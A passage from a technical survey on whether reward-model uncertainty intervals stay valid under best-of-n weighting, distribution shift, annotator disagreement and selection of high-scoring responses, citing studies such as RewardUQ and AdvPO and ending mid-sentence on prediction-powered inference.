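Best-of-n has milder weights. Let u be the share of the language model's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹, and it could be any of the n draws. Its weight is therefore

w = n·uⁿ⁻¹.

In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues derive a general version that allows for repeated responses. Since u is at most 1, the weight is at most n.

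Leaving out the weights can greatly reduce coverage. Suppose the 5% of responses that an ordinary interval misses are also the 5% with the highest scores. The interval then covers the best of 64 responses only if none of the 64 is in that top 5%, which has probability 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%.

To see how much the weights cost, assume that the calibration responses come from the same language model, one for each prompt, and that the prompts and the annotators' standards don't change. Assume also that there are no ties and that the developer knows every u exactly. Then u is uniform between 0 and 1 in the calibration set, the average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

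∫₀¹ n²u²ⁿ⁻² du = n²/(2n − 1).

By the rule of thumb, m calibration responses are therefore worth about m(2n − 1)/n². The last column of the table is calculated separately. A selected response gets an infinite interval if its weight exceeds about m/19, which happens for roughly 1 − m/(19n) of selected responses when n is large enough.

| n | Effective size of 1,000 calibration responses | Selected responses with an infinite 95% interval |
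|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | None |
| 4 | 438 | None |
| 16 | 121 | None |
| 64 | 31 | About 18% |
| 256 | 8 | About 79% |

A finite 95% interval needs at least 19 equally weighted points, so 31 is barely enough and 8 is too few. At n = 64, the responses with the highest ranks still get infinite intervals, even though the effective size looks sufficient. On a bounded rating scale, an infinite interval is the whole scale.

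Pournaderi's results suggest an even smaller effective size if the aim is reliable coverage from one particular calibration set. In his bound, the effective size is m divided by the average weight among the 5% of new cases with the largest weights. Some shifts reduce it only slightly, because the large weights affect only a rare group. But for best-of-n, this average is about 0.975n, close to the maximum, so 1,000 responses have an effective size of about 16 at n = 64 and 4 at n = 256. These figures describe the worst case, in which the largest errors occur at the highest scores, which is a serious possibility for a reward model.

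The number of ratings needed grows in proportion to n. An effective size of 19 requires about 9.5n calibration responses, or about 119,000 for the best-of-12,500 experiments of Coste and colleagues. Developers also have to estimate u. At n = 64, the weight is 2.5 for u = 0.95 but 60 for u = 0.999, so a few extra responses per prompt can't estimate u precisely enough. The estimator by Schweisthal and colleagues needs at least n − 1 extra responses to each prompt, although only the reward model has to score them.

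### Shifts without known weights

No formula gives the weights when a reward model is applied to prompts from new users or responses from another company's language model. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights by training a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being new, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). This worked with five covariates, but they warn that the ratio is hard to estimate when there are many. Even in the airfoil data, one type of classifier sometimes assigned a probability of 1, which made the weight infinite until they capped the probability at 0.99.

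A classifier could use the reward model's embeddings instead of the full text, but it would then miss any difference the encoder doesn't capture. If the encoder gives correct and incorrect medical answers the same embedding, the classifier can't detect that incorrect answers have become more common. The estimated weights would stay near 1, and the intervals would remain too narrow. Weights also can't correct for a change in the annotators' standards, because that changes the outcomes for a given response.

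Collecting new ratings is often better. If annotators rate 1,000 responses that best-of-64 selected, each for a different prompt, those ratings are exchangeable with future selections and count as 1,000 points instead of 31. This is harder during reinforcement learning, because every update changes the language model and the calibration set gradually goes out of date.

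## Are reported intervals calibrated on benchmarks unlike the training data?

Developers usually apply a reward model to prompts and responses that differ from its training data, so its intervals need to be calibrated on those inputs too. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares four ways of computing intervals on such inputs.

The study trained reward models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork collection (about 77,000) and the data used to train the Tulu 3 language model (about 273,000). It tested every model on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The encoders were general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion.

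| Method | Source of the spread | Largest encoder | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small neural networks on one frozen embedding | 32 billion | 2 standard deviations |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | 4 billion | Not stated |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on the last embedding of a DPO-trained model | 4 billion | 2 standard deviations |
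| Bayesian linear head | Last-layer Laplace | 32 billion | 0.5 standard deviations |

*RewardUQ* measures calibration error by sorting predictions into bins by predicted probability and averaging the gap between prediction and observed frequency. On RewardBench, this error was typically below 0.10 for the predictions and below 0.04 for the bounds. The project page omits "typically", but the paper reports an exception in which the head ensemble's bound error rose sharply with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 encoder. The paper attributes this rise to overfitting.

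The choice of encoder, including whether it had already been trained on preferences, mattered more than the method. The Bayesian head ranked first in most settings but ranked below the head ensemble after training on UltraFeedback. Larger encoders brought diminishing gains because confident errors didn't fall as fast as confident correct predictions rose.

These rankings come from a score that combines accuracy and confidence. Let T and F be the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, and let CT and CF be the shares that are also confident, meaning that the two responses' intervals don't overlap. The score is

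CT/(T + 0.2F) − CF/(F + 0.2T).

A reward model that is right 80% of the time and gives intervals of zero width scores 0.40. If wider intervals leave it confident on only half of the pairs, with 48% of all pairs right and 2% wrong, it scores 0.52. The score favors intervals that separate right answers from wrong ones, whatever their confidence level.

### What a bound error of 0.04 shows

The bound error counts only violations, not excess width, yet even bounds with no width can score well. The researchers score each comparison in both orders, so every overestimate in one bin has a matching underestimate in the mirror-image bin. If both bounds equal the prediction, only half of these errors count, and the bound error is exactly half the calibration error. A reward model with a calibration error below 0.10 would therefore have a bound error below 0.05 without any estimate of uncertainty, and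 the reported bound error of 0.04 is only slightly under that threshold.

Averaging over bins can also hide the failure of every interval. Suppose a reward model predicts a preference probability of 0.6 for every pair, with bounds of 0.5 and 0.7. The true probability is 0.45 for half the pairs and 0.75 for the rest. The favored response wins 60% of the time on average, so the calibration error and the bound error are both zero, even though none of the intervals contains the true probability.

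The reported figures also come from models tuned for calibration. On about 1,000 UltraFeedback validation comparisons, the researchers discarded settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01, then picked the remaining setting with the highest ranking score. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, and it didn't use RewardBench. For the two encoders whose calibration they plot in detail, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the bound error stayed below 0.01 on RewardBench as well. That is decent evidence that tuned predictions can stay roughly calibrated on average when the prompts change, but not that the intervals have 95% coverage, which none of the metrics measure.

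### What confidence level do the bounds have?

The intervals' half-widths don't correspond to any stated confidence level. Two standard deviations would give about 95% coverage if the spread among heads were the standard error of a normally distributed estimate, but the spread among heads that share one encoder doesn't include label noise or encoder error.

For the Bayesian head, 0.5 standard deviations would give a 38% interval if the posterior were right. However, its matrix is Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ + λI, without the logistic weights σ′ that belong in front of each term. The *RewardUQ* researchers omit them so that they can add new comparisons without recomputing the whole sum. Each weight is at most 1/4, so the omission overstates the information in the comparisons at least fourfold and cuts the standard deviation at least in half wherever the comparisons dominate λI. The half-width is then at most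 0.25 correct standard deviations, which gives a level of at most

2Φ(0.25) − 1 ≈ 20%.

If the training pairs typically have a margin of 2, the weight is 0.10 and the level is about 13%.

The unweighted matrix comes from *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024), a method for choosing which comparisons to label. Its theory compensates for the missing weights by multiplying the ridge term λI by a constant κ and the error bound by √κ. κ is one divided by the smallest possible weight, so √κ is at least 2, and about 7.5 if margins can reach 4. The Bayesian head's intervals include neither factor.

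A separate problem with the ridge term makes the intervals too wide. The published objective for fitting the head is the average loss per comparison plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². Multiplying by n, the number of comparisons, gives the total loss plus (nλ/2)‖θ‖², so the posterior precision that matches the fit contains nλI, whereas the interval formula uses λI. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, one of the selected values, the ridge should be 620 instead of 0.01. In a direction where no training pair differs, the interval formula gives a standard deviation of 10 per unit, while the matching posterior gives 0.04.

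Together, the two discrepancies make the level depend on how much the training pairs vary. Let a be the average squared difference between a pair's two embeddings along one direction, and assume that differences along this direction are uncorrelated with those along the others. When the comparisons contribute much more than λ to the published matrix, the half-width is about 0.5√(σ′ + λ/a) standard deviations of the matching posterior. The table uses σ′ = 1/4.

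| Variation within training pairs (a) | Half-width in matching standard deviations | Implied level |
|---|---|---|
| 100λ | 0.25 | 20% |
| λ | 0.56 | 42% |
| λ/15 | 1.95 | 95% |
| None | About 125 | Almost 100% |

These are posterior probabilities, not coverage rates. In the second row, the penalty shrinks the fitted weight by about 80%, so even a correct 95% credible interval could miss the best linear reward most of the time.

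Combining the bounds for two responses changes the level again, because the framework adds their half-widths instead of using the standard error of the margin. In the earlier example with two embedding entries, the data were 510 comparisons that differed in detail and 20 that differed in the use of tables. If we ignore the ridge, the Bayesian head's formula gives the following intervals.

| Embeddings of the two responses | Correct standard error of the margin | Half-width from the formula | Implied level |
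|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (2, 1) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 99% |
| (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.11 | 18% |

The intervals are too wide for pairs of similar responses and far too narrow for pairs of opposite ones, so no single multiplier could fix both. This matters little when ranking methods on a benchmark, but a user who reads the bounds as a confidence interval can't tell what the actual coverage is for a given pair.

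### New benchmarks and new prompts

Most other studies test predicted probabilities and give no bounds. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of only 0.028 on RM-Bench, another reward-model benchmark. But it converted score margins to probabilities with a formula fitted to half of RM-Bench, then tested on the other half. The result shows that labels from the new distribution can repair calibration, but it doesn't show that the original scores were calibrated there.

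Without such a repair, errors can be large. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a calibration error on RewardBench of 0.27 for a Qwen-2.5-32B baseline, and 0.11 and 0.05 for two versions of its own reward model. The paper calculates the error from ratings grouped as bad, normal or good, so these numbers aren't comparable with errors for pairs.

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response among four. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest that a small mistake can ruin a math answer, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness. If so, a low calibration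 error on the whole benchmark is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on math.

The reported numbers need some caution because the published formula divides each response's raw score by the sum of the four scores, without first exponentiating them as Bradley-Terry rewards require. For scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the correct probability for the first response is 53%, but the published formula gives 50%. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the preferences, but it lowers the formula's result to 27%. If the code follows the formula, part of the measured error comes from arbitrary constants in the scores.

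*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tests a milder change, from some UltraFeedback prompts to others. A synthetic judge relabeled the data, and five models were trained on separate sets of prompts. On new prompts, the ensemble picked the wrong response in 24.3% of all comparisons, and 40.6% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where its members disagreed most. Since the members share no training prompts, their disagreement includes sampling variation, which is missed by an ensemble whose members differ only in random seed. But part of the link between disagreement and error is automatic, because predicted probabilities vary most near 50%, where errors are common even without any uncertainty about the model.

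### Changed responses and languages

Translation is a convenient test because it changes the text while keeping most of the content. For ordinary language models, the effect on calibration is large. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), LLaMA 3 had an average calibration error of 0.046 on exam questions in English and 0.231 in other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) finds the same failure in models whose probabilities are used directly to make decisions. It also finds translations written by language models easier than human translations of the same items, so tests on machine-translated text may understate the problem.

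*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) examines an OpenAssistant reward model trained on English comparisons of summaries. It translates the test data into French, Spanish and German, changing prompts and responses separately.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
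| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Changing the responses did far more damage than changing the prompts. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which puts average confidence at about 87% on the English data and 86% with translated responses. Confidence would then have hardly changed, while accuracy fell by almost 7 percentage points. The reward model was old and small, so the size of the effect may be different in current models.

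LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Moderate noise in the responses made calibration worse. Heavy noise made it better than on clean text, because confidence then fell as far as accuracy had. A reward model that assigns 50% to gibberish is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between responses, so calibration can improve with distance from the training data while the scores become less useful.

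One warning signal that has been tested is −log(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. A pair with translated responses had a higher value than an English pair with probability 0.73, or 0.63 when only the prompts were translated. The signal depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which comparisons don't determine, so it may not work for another equally good reward model.

Calibration can hold when the data shifts. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's probabilities stayed close to the true accuracy while the language model it was training changed its answers.

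### Changed annotators

Different people can also judge the same responses. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. In one, MultiPref, annotators had diverging preferences on 39% of pairs. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model gave its favored response an average probability of 84% when the annotators agreed on a winner. The average was still 76% when most of them had called a tie, where one would expect close to 50%.

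Part of this overconfidence comes from the usual practice of training on majority votes. If 70% of annotators prefer a response, the majority of five will favor it 84% of the time. An interval computed from majority votes is therefore an interval for the 84%, even if its user wants the 70% chance that one more annotator would prefer the response. When the same researchers trained their own Bradley-Terry model on every individual label rather than on majority votes, its average probability on ties in MultiPref fell from 66% to 58%.

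*PEBS* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to pooled labels describes an average rater who may not match any actual annotator. Suppose 90% of one group and 50% of another prefer a response, and the training data contain both groups equally. An interval around 70% is then right for the pool, but if only the second group uses the product, it misses the 50% rate among users.

Scores also follow people's ratings least on disputed pairs. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the rank correlation between human ratings and one 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores was 0.25 over 500 comparisons and 0.17 over the 375 with the most disagreement. Part of this drop is expected, since average ratings vary less when people disagree.

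### How to measure coverage

Researchers in other fields have measured how coverage changes as test data move further from the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) tested prediction intervals on seven datasets at several levels of shift. On data similar to the training data, the conformal methods had nearly nominal coverage on every dataset. Coverage fell under a mild shift and fell sharply under a severe one, where no method that had to make a prediction for every case kept its nominal coverage. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) found a similar decline as the shift grew.

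Those tests count how often an interval contains an observed outcome, but a true reward margin is never observed. Process reward models, which estimate the probability that a partly finished solution will end in the right answer, are easier to test this way because researchers can compare the estimate with an actual success rate. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that existing process reward models consistently overestimated success, especially when a weaker language model had to finish the solution. Several standard corrections did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems.

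For reward models trained on comparisons, the most direct test is a simulation in which the true reward is known:

1. Use the scores of a large reward model as the true reward. It should come from a different model family than the encoder under test, so that the two share fewer errors. Rescale its margins so that simulated annotators disagree about as often as real ones.
2. Fix a set of test pairs and group them by distance from the training data, from new pairs of the familiar kind to new prompts, responses from unfamiliar language models, and other languages.
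3. Draw new prompts, response pairs and Bradley-Terry labels from the training distribution. Refit the whole pipeline, including the encoder, the choice of λ, any calibration filter and the interval.
4. Repeat the third step many times. For each test pair, count how often the interval contains the true margin.

The grouping in the second step should not rely on the tested encoder's own embeddings, because they can make an unfamiliar response look familiar.

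Liu, Lu and Sun ran 2,000 repetitions of this kind, but they had no encoder to train. Fine-tuning a network 2,000 times usually takes too much compute, but far fewer repetitions can reveal large failures. In 20 repetitions, an interval with 95% coverage has a 1.6% chance of missing four or more times, while one with 70% coverage has an 89% chance. Adding thousands of test pairs doesn't replace repetitions, because all the pairs in one repetition share the same trained network and its errors.

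The simulation can also show why an interval fails. If the margins vary more across repetitions than the reported standard errors imply, the interval is too narrow, and bootstrapping the pipeline would help. A bootstrap wouldn't help if the standard errors match that variation but the average margin differs from the true margin, because the interval is then centered on the wrong value.

Researchers should also check each interval against the best linear reward. In a simulation, they can easily find this reward by fitting a head on each trained encoder to the exact preference probabilities for a very large pool of pairs. If an interval covers the best linear reward but not the true margin, its width is right and the embedding is poor. If it misses both, there is a statistical error, such as using the labels twice. As a control, researchers can freeze the encoder and make the true reward linear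 in its embedding. Coverage should then be near 95% in every group, and if it isn't, there are probably too few comparisons per head weight.

The public *RewardUQ* code would be a good starting point because it already trains all four methods on encoders as small as 0.6 billion parameters. It returns a reward and two bounds for each response, so a fair test would require adding a function to compute the standard error of a margin. The test would also require replacing the current multipliers with a nominal level for each method.

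Simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so intervals with good coverage in this test could still fail when real annotators are inattentive or share biases. Researchers could simulate these problems too, or collect many real labels for a few hundred pairs in each group. When preferences are evenly split, the standard error of the estimated preference probability is 5 percentage points with 100 annotators per pair but 25 with the four in MultiPref, which is too imprecise to check most intervals.

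## Do intervals hold for responses chosen for their high predicted reward?

People who assemble a benchmark usually pick its responses without regard to the reward model's errors, so the model overrates some and underrates others. Optimization selects the responses with the highest scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the model overrates it. The more responses a developer searches, the more the model tends to overrate the top-scoring one. A reward model can therefore do well on unfamiliar prompts and still overrate the responses that a language model learns to give when trained on its scores.

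Auction bidders have the same problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated the prize's value. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01.

### The winner's interval

Suppose a reward model scores n equally good responses with independent, normally distributed errors, and each response gets a valid 95% interval of ±1.96 standard errors. The winner is then simply the response with the largest error. Its interval contains the true reward only if none of the n errors exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and each stays below that limit with probability 0.975. Coverage for the winner is therefore almost exactly

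0.975ⁿ,

which is 67% for n = 16 and 20% for n = 64. On average, the reward model overrates the best of 64 by 2.3 standard errors.

Coverage is better when the responses really differ in quality. If the true rewards of the 64 responses vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average response is real, and coverage is 65%. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same effect with ordinary 90% intervals. The intervals contained the winner's true value 0.85% of the time when all candidates were equally good and 88.8% of the time when the candidates differed strongly.

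Correlated errors also reduce the bias from selection, because an error shared by every response doesn't affect which one is chosen. The table shows how often the nominal 95% interval for the chosen response contains its true reward when all n responses are equally good.

| n | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| 16 | 67% | 81% | 92% |
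| 64 | 20% | 65% | 90% |
| 256 | 0.2% | 48% | 87% |

The improvement in the right-hand column disappears for margins, though that column may look like the realistic one because two answers to the same prompt usually have a lot in common. Suppose a developer wants to know how much better the winner is than a reference response picked in advance, whose error has the same structure. The shared error cancels in the margin, leaving only the individual errors, which decided the winner. At n = 64, the ordinary 95% interval for this margin contains the true value 65% of the time, whatever the correlation.

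### Widening the interval

For best-of-n, the Bonferroni correction described earlier widens the intervals by a tolerable amount. It raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.96 for 16 candidates, 3.36 for 64 and 4.61 for 12,500. The correction is valid if the language model that wrote the candidates wasn't trained on the labels used to fit the head.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) narrows these intervals by concentrating on the candidates that had a realistic chance of winning. If the winner is far ahead of the rest, the interval approaches the ordinary one. Zrnic and Fithian also point out that using the joint distribution of the errors helps most when the errors are highly correlated. A developer can easily simulate this distribution for a reward head by drawing many heads from the estimated sampling distribution and recording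 the largest standardized error among the candidates each time. With 64 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, the multiplier falls from 3.36 to about 2.6.

Neufeld and colleagues object that good average coverage can hide failures. In one simulation, one candidate was four standard errors better than all the others. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals covered the selected candidate's value 98.3% of the time overall. When the wrong candidate was selected, they covered it only 81.1% of the time, and uncorrected intervals never did. A reward model's intervals would also be least reliable when it had picked the wrong response. The conditional intervals described earlier avoid this problem, but Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof that the standard version has infinite expected length.

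### Why a multiplier of 65 doesn't help

Reinforcement learning has no fixed list of candidates, because every update changes what the language model writes. Training can also amplify a single error. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip, and the reward model scores four responses. It gives 20 to a long response full of buzzwords and 8 to a good short one. The average score is 9, so GRPO strongly reinforces the long response and slightly discourages the good one.

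To be safe against any response that training might find, the intervals have to hold for every embedding difference d at once. If S is the covariance matrix of the estimated head and the embedding has p entries, then in large samples, with 95% probability, every d satisfies

|dᵀ(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ √(χ²ₚ) · √(dᵀSd),

where χ²ₚ is the 95th percentile of a sum of p squared standard normal variables. This is a large-sample version of the ellipsoid around the head. For p = 4,096, the percentile is about 4,246, so the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 65.

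For a margin of 1 with a standard error of 0.1, the ordinary interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The simultaneous interval runs from −5.5 to 7.5, which allows a preference probability anywhere between 0.4% and 99.9%. It multiplies the standard error by about 65 because it has to hold for every direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, including embeddings that no text would produce. The multiplier would be only 5.6 if all the relevant differences lay in 20 directions known in advance, but developers don't know beforehand which directions training will exploit.

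Even this wide interval leaves out encoder error. When two responses share an embedding, the standard error of their margin is zero, so multiplying it by 65 still gives an interval of zero width. Optimization makes this omission more dangerous because it can steer the language model toward responses that get high predicted rewards because of what the encoder misses.

Sample splitting, which Neufeld and colleagues also review, protects against errors in the head with much narrower intervals. A developer can freeze the encoder, fit two heads to separate halves of the comparisons, optimize against one and compute the interval from the other. The ordinary multiplier of 1.96 is then valid for any number of candidates, and even after reinforcement learning, provided that the second half's labels weren't used in training or selection. These intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as those from all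 the comparisons, rather than 33 times. However, the two heads share an encoder, so if a language model exploits the encoder's errors to get too high a reward from one head, it will usually get too high a reward from the other too.

### AdvPO's uncertainty and the gap to the gold reward

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO's uncertainty formula during reinforcement learning. They used two datasets, one of dialogues and one of Reddit summaries. For each dataset, they trained a 13-billion-parameter gold reward model and used it to label comparisons for a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the reward model under test. They then trained a language model to maximize the proxy's reward for 1,500 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the original model, to make overoptimization as severe as possible.

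They logged the language model's responses every 10 steps and plotted the uncertainty against the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The uncertainty rose with the gap on both datasets. Disagreement among an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models followed the gap less closely, especially on summaries, and adding two more models didn't fix this.

The experiment shows that the uncertainty correlates with the gap, but it doesn't measure coverage. Both grew during training, so the number of training steps would also have correlated with the gap. Measuring coverage would require counting how often the gold reward fell inside the proxy's interval, after adjusting for the 30% of training pairs that Zhang and colleagues randomly mislabeled. If they mislabeled pairs by flipping the labels, a gold margin of 2 produces the same preference probability as a margin of 0.63 would without mislabeling,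 so even a perfectly fitted proxy would have margins on the wrong scale.

A separate experiment used real human preferences and compared the trained language models' responses. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people settled ties and contradictory verdicts. AdvPO won 31% of 200 dialogue comparisons against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and lost 20%. It won 75% of 100 summary comparisons against PPO and lost 18%.

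Part of this advantage came from the good reference responses that AdvPO uses as a guide alongside its uncertainty estimates. Its lead on summaries shrank against a version of PPO that used the same references. AdvPO won 55% of those comparisons and lost 39%, and the 95% interval for the 16-point difference runs from about −3 to 35 points. The uncertainty estimates probably help, but win rates don't measure whether AdvPO's intervals have the right width.

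### Choosing the highest lower bound

Optimization is particularly likely to pick responses that the comparisons rarely covered, because a single lucky label can make a rare, poor response look good. Even if two responses differ by 1 in true reward, the worse one still wins 27% of comparisons. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes a problem with three possible responses in which DPO and several similar methods have at least about a 10% chance of ending up well below the best achievable reward, regardless of the number of comparisons. Keeping the language model close to its starting point doesn't prevent this.

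Choosing the response with the highest lower bound addresses this problem. Suppose 58 of 64 candidates are familiar, with a standard error of 0.2, and the other six are unfamiliar, with a standard error of 1 and a true reward that is 0.5 lower. If the errors are independent, choosing the highest score picks one of the six worse responses about 67% of the time, compared with about 3% for choosing the highest 95% lower bound. But if the encoder makes the six look familiar, all 64 get a reported standard error of 0.2, so the penalty is the same for every response and the chance of picking one of the six returns to about 67%.

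The lower bound for the chosen response isn't necessarily valid either. When all the standard errors are equal, the response with the highest score also has the highest lower bound. With 64 equally good responses and independent errors, that bound is above the true reward 80% of the time.

In their simulations, Liu, Lu and Sun checked the intervals at four responses fixed in advance, not at responses chosen for their high predicted reward. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true reward 92% to 95% of the time, and the average length of the interval for one of the responses fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 600. The method therefore worked as the theory predicts for these fixed responses.

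They then applied the lower-bound rule to real text. A Mistral model wrote 128 answers to each of 805 AlpacaFarm prompts, and the head trained on PRISM chose among the first n. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, Eurus-RM, supplied the gold reward.

| n | Gold reward, highest score | Gold reward, highest lower bound | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 | 0.7% |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 | 1.7% |
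| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 | 2.1% |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 | 1.1% |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 | 2.2% |

The lower bound gave better results at every n. It also did better in 12 of 15 comparisons where both rules included another penalty, such as one for moving away from the original model. However, the published averages have no standard errors, and the comparisons reuse many of the same answers, so the 12-of-15 result is weaker evidence than it seems.

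The rule also did almost nothing to prevent overoptimization. From n = 40 to n = 128, the gold reward fell by 17% with either rule. A penalty for distance from the original model's answers, which uses no uncertainty estimate, did far better, with gold rewards from 342 to 387. The rule may have had little effect because the standard errors barely differ between answers, as the matching widths of the two published intervals suggest. Subtracting nearly the same amount from every score rarely changes which answer scores highest.

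### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

Researchers can also check a penalty against correct answers, which avoids errors that a gold reward model might share with the proxy. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on typical responses to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They then subtracted a multiple of the network's error from each response's score, because a large error means the response is probably unfamiliar.

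The best-of-n tests used up to 512 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the best accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 81.3%, then 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 13.6%, then 11.9% |
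| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 18.5%, then 11.0% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong answer first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On the other two problem sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward worked better than combining familiarity with the reward.

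This is stronger evidence than the AdvPO plots that an uncertainty signal can improve selection. But the penalty measures how unusual a response is, not how far its reward may be from the truth. Yu and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced the features more accurately but were slightly worse at spotting bad answers, because they also reproduced unfamiliar features well. The penalty therefore depends partly on the network's size, and it doesn't provide a confidence level.

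Neither Yu and colleagues nor Liu, Lu and Sun measured how often an interval contained the true or gold reward of a selected response, or collected new human labels for those responses. Pan and colleagues warn that their conformal intervals may become unreliable if training changes the responses a lot.

### Is it enough to rank responses by their error?

A penalty based on badly calibrated standard errors can still work for choosing responses. If the standard errors are all too small by the same factor, a larger penalty weight compensates.

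The argument depends on being free to tune the weight. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty whose weight theory sets. Let β be the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the uncertainty about a reward is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the pessimistic reward is

μ − s²/(2β).

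With β = 0.1 and s = 0.5, this subtracts 1.25. If the reported s is only 0.25, it subtracts 0.31. A developer could compensate by quadrupling the weight, but only if the weight is tuned rather than fixed at its theoretical value. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the tuned weights in earlier ensemble methods may have hidden miscalibration in this way.

Tuning also fails if the reported errors are wrong by different factors for different responses, even when they are in the right order. In the next table, the encoder hides most of the uncertainty about response C.

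| Response | Score | Reported standard error | True standard error | Score minus reported error | Score minus 6 × reported error | Score minus true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| C | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

With correct standard errors and a weight of 1, B has the highest penalized score. With the reported errors, C scores highest at weights below 4.5 and A at weights above 4.5. B does not score highest at any weight, although the reported errors rank the three responses correctly by uncertainty. Because the penalty weighs reward against uncertainty, choosing the right response requires the correct relative sizes of the errors, not just their order.

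A correct ranking of responses by uncertainty is enough if developers use it only to filter responses, for example by discarding the most uncertain tenth or sending them to human reviewers, or to choose between responses with nearly equal scores. If they instead subtract a weighted error from the predicted reward, the reported errors must also be wrong by roughly the same factor for all responses, and developers have to tune the weight on new labels for responses selected in the same way as in deployment.

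A penalty weight tuned on one kind of prompt may not suit another. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues got the best results by combining the reward with a fairly strong penalty, while on BigBench-Hard the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. The right weight also depends on the number of candidates, n, because the selected response's typical error grows with n. A developer who wants to promise that a selected response has a 95% probability of exceeding some quality threshold needs to know the size of the error, which a ranking doesn't provide.

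## Is a valid interval easier to get for an average than for one response?

A valid interval is easier to get for an average than for one response. An interval for one new response must allow for a large error on that response in particular. Labels for other responses help only if the encoder correctly shows which of them resemble the new one, so the interval depends on an assumption about the embedding. An error on one response has little effect on an average. If the reward model is off by 1 on a single response in 10,000, the average over all of them changes by only 0.0001. If the model is wrong about many responses, developers can estimate the average error from a random sample of human labels and subtract it, whichever encoder the model uses.

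The two averages that matter most in practice are the mean reward of a policy and the win rate between two policies. A policy here means a language model together with any rule for choosing among its responses. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer the first policy's response.

### Correcting an average with a few labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe the simplest version. Suppose annotators compare two policies on n prompts, and a reward model predicts the outcomes on those prompts and on N others. Let f be the predicted probability that the first policy wins, and let z be 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise. The estimated win rate is

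(average of f on the N unlabeled prompts) − (average of f − z on the n labeled prompts).

The first average is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias. Because the two samples are independent, the standard error is
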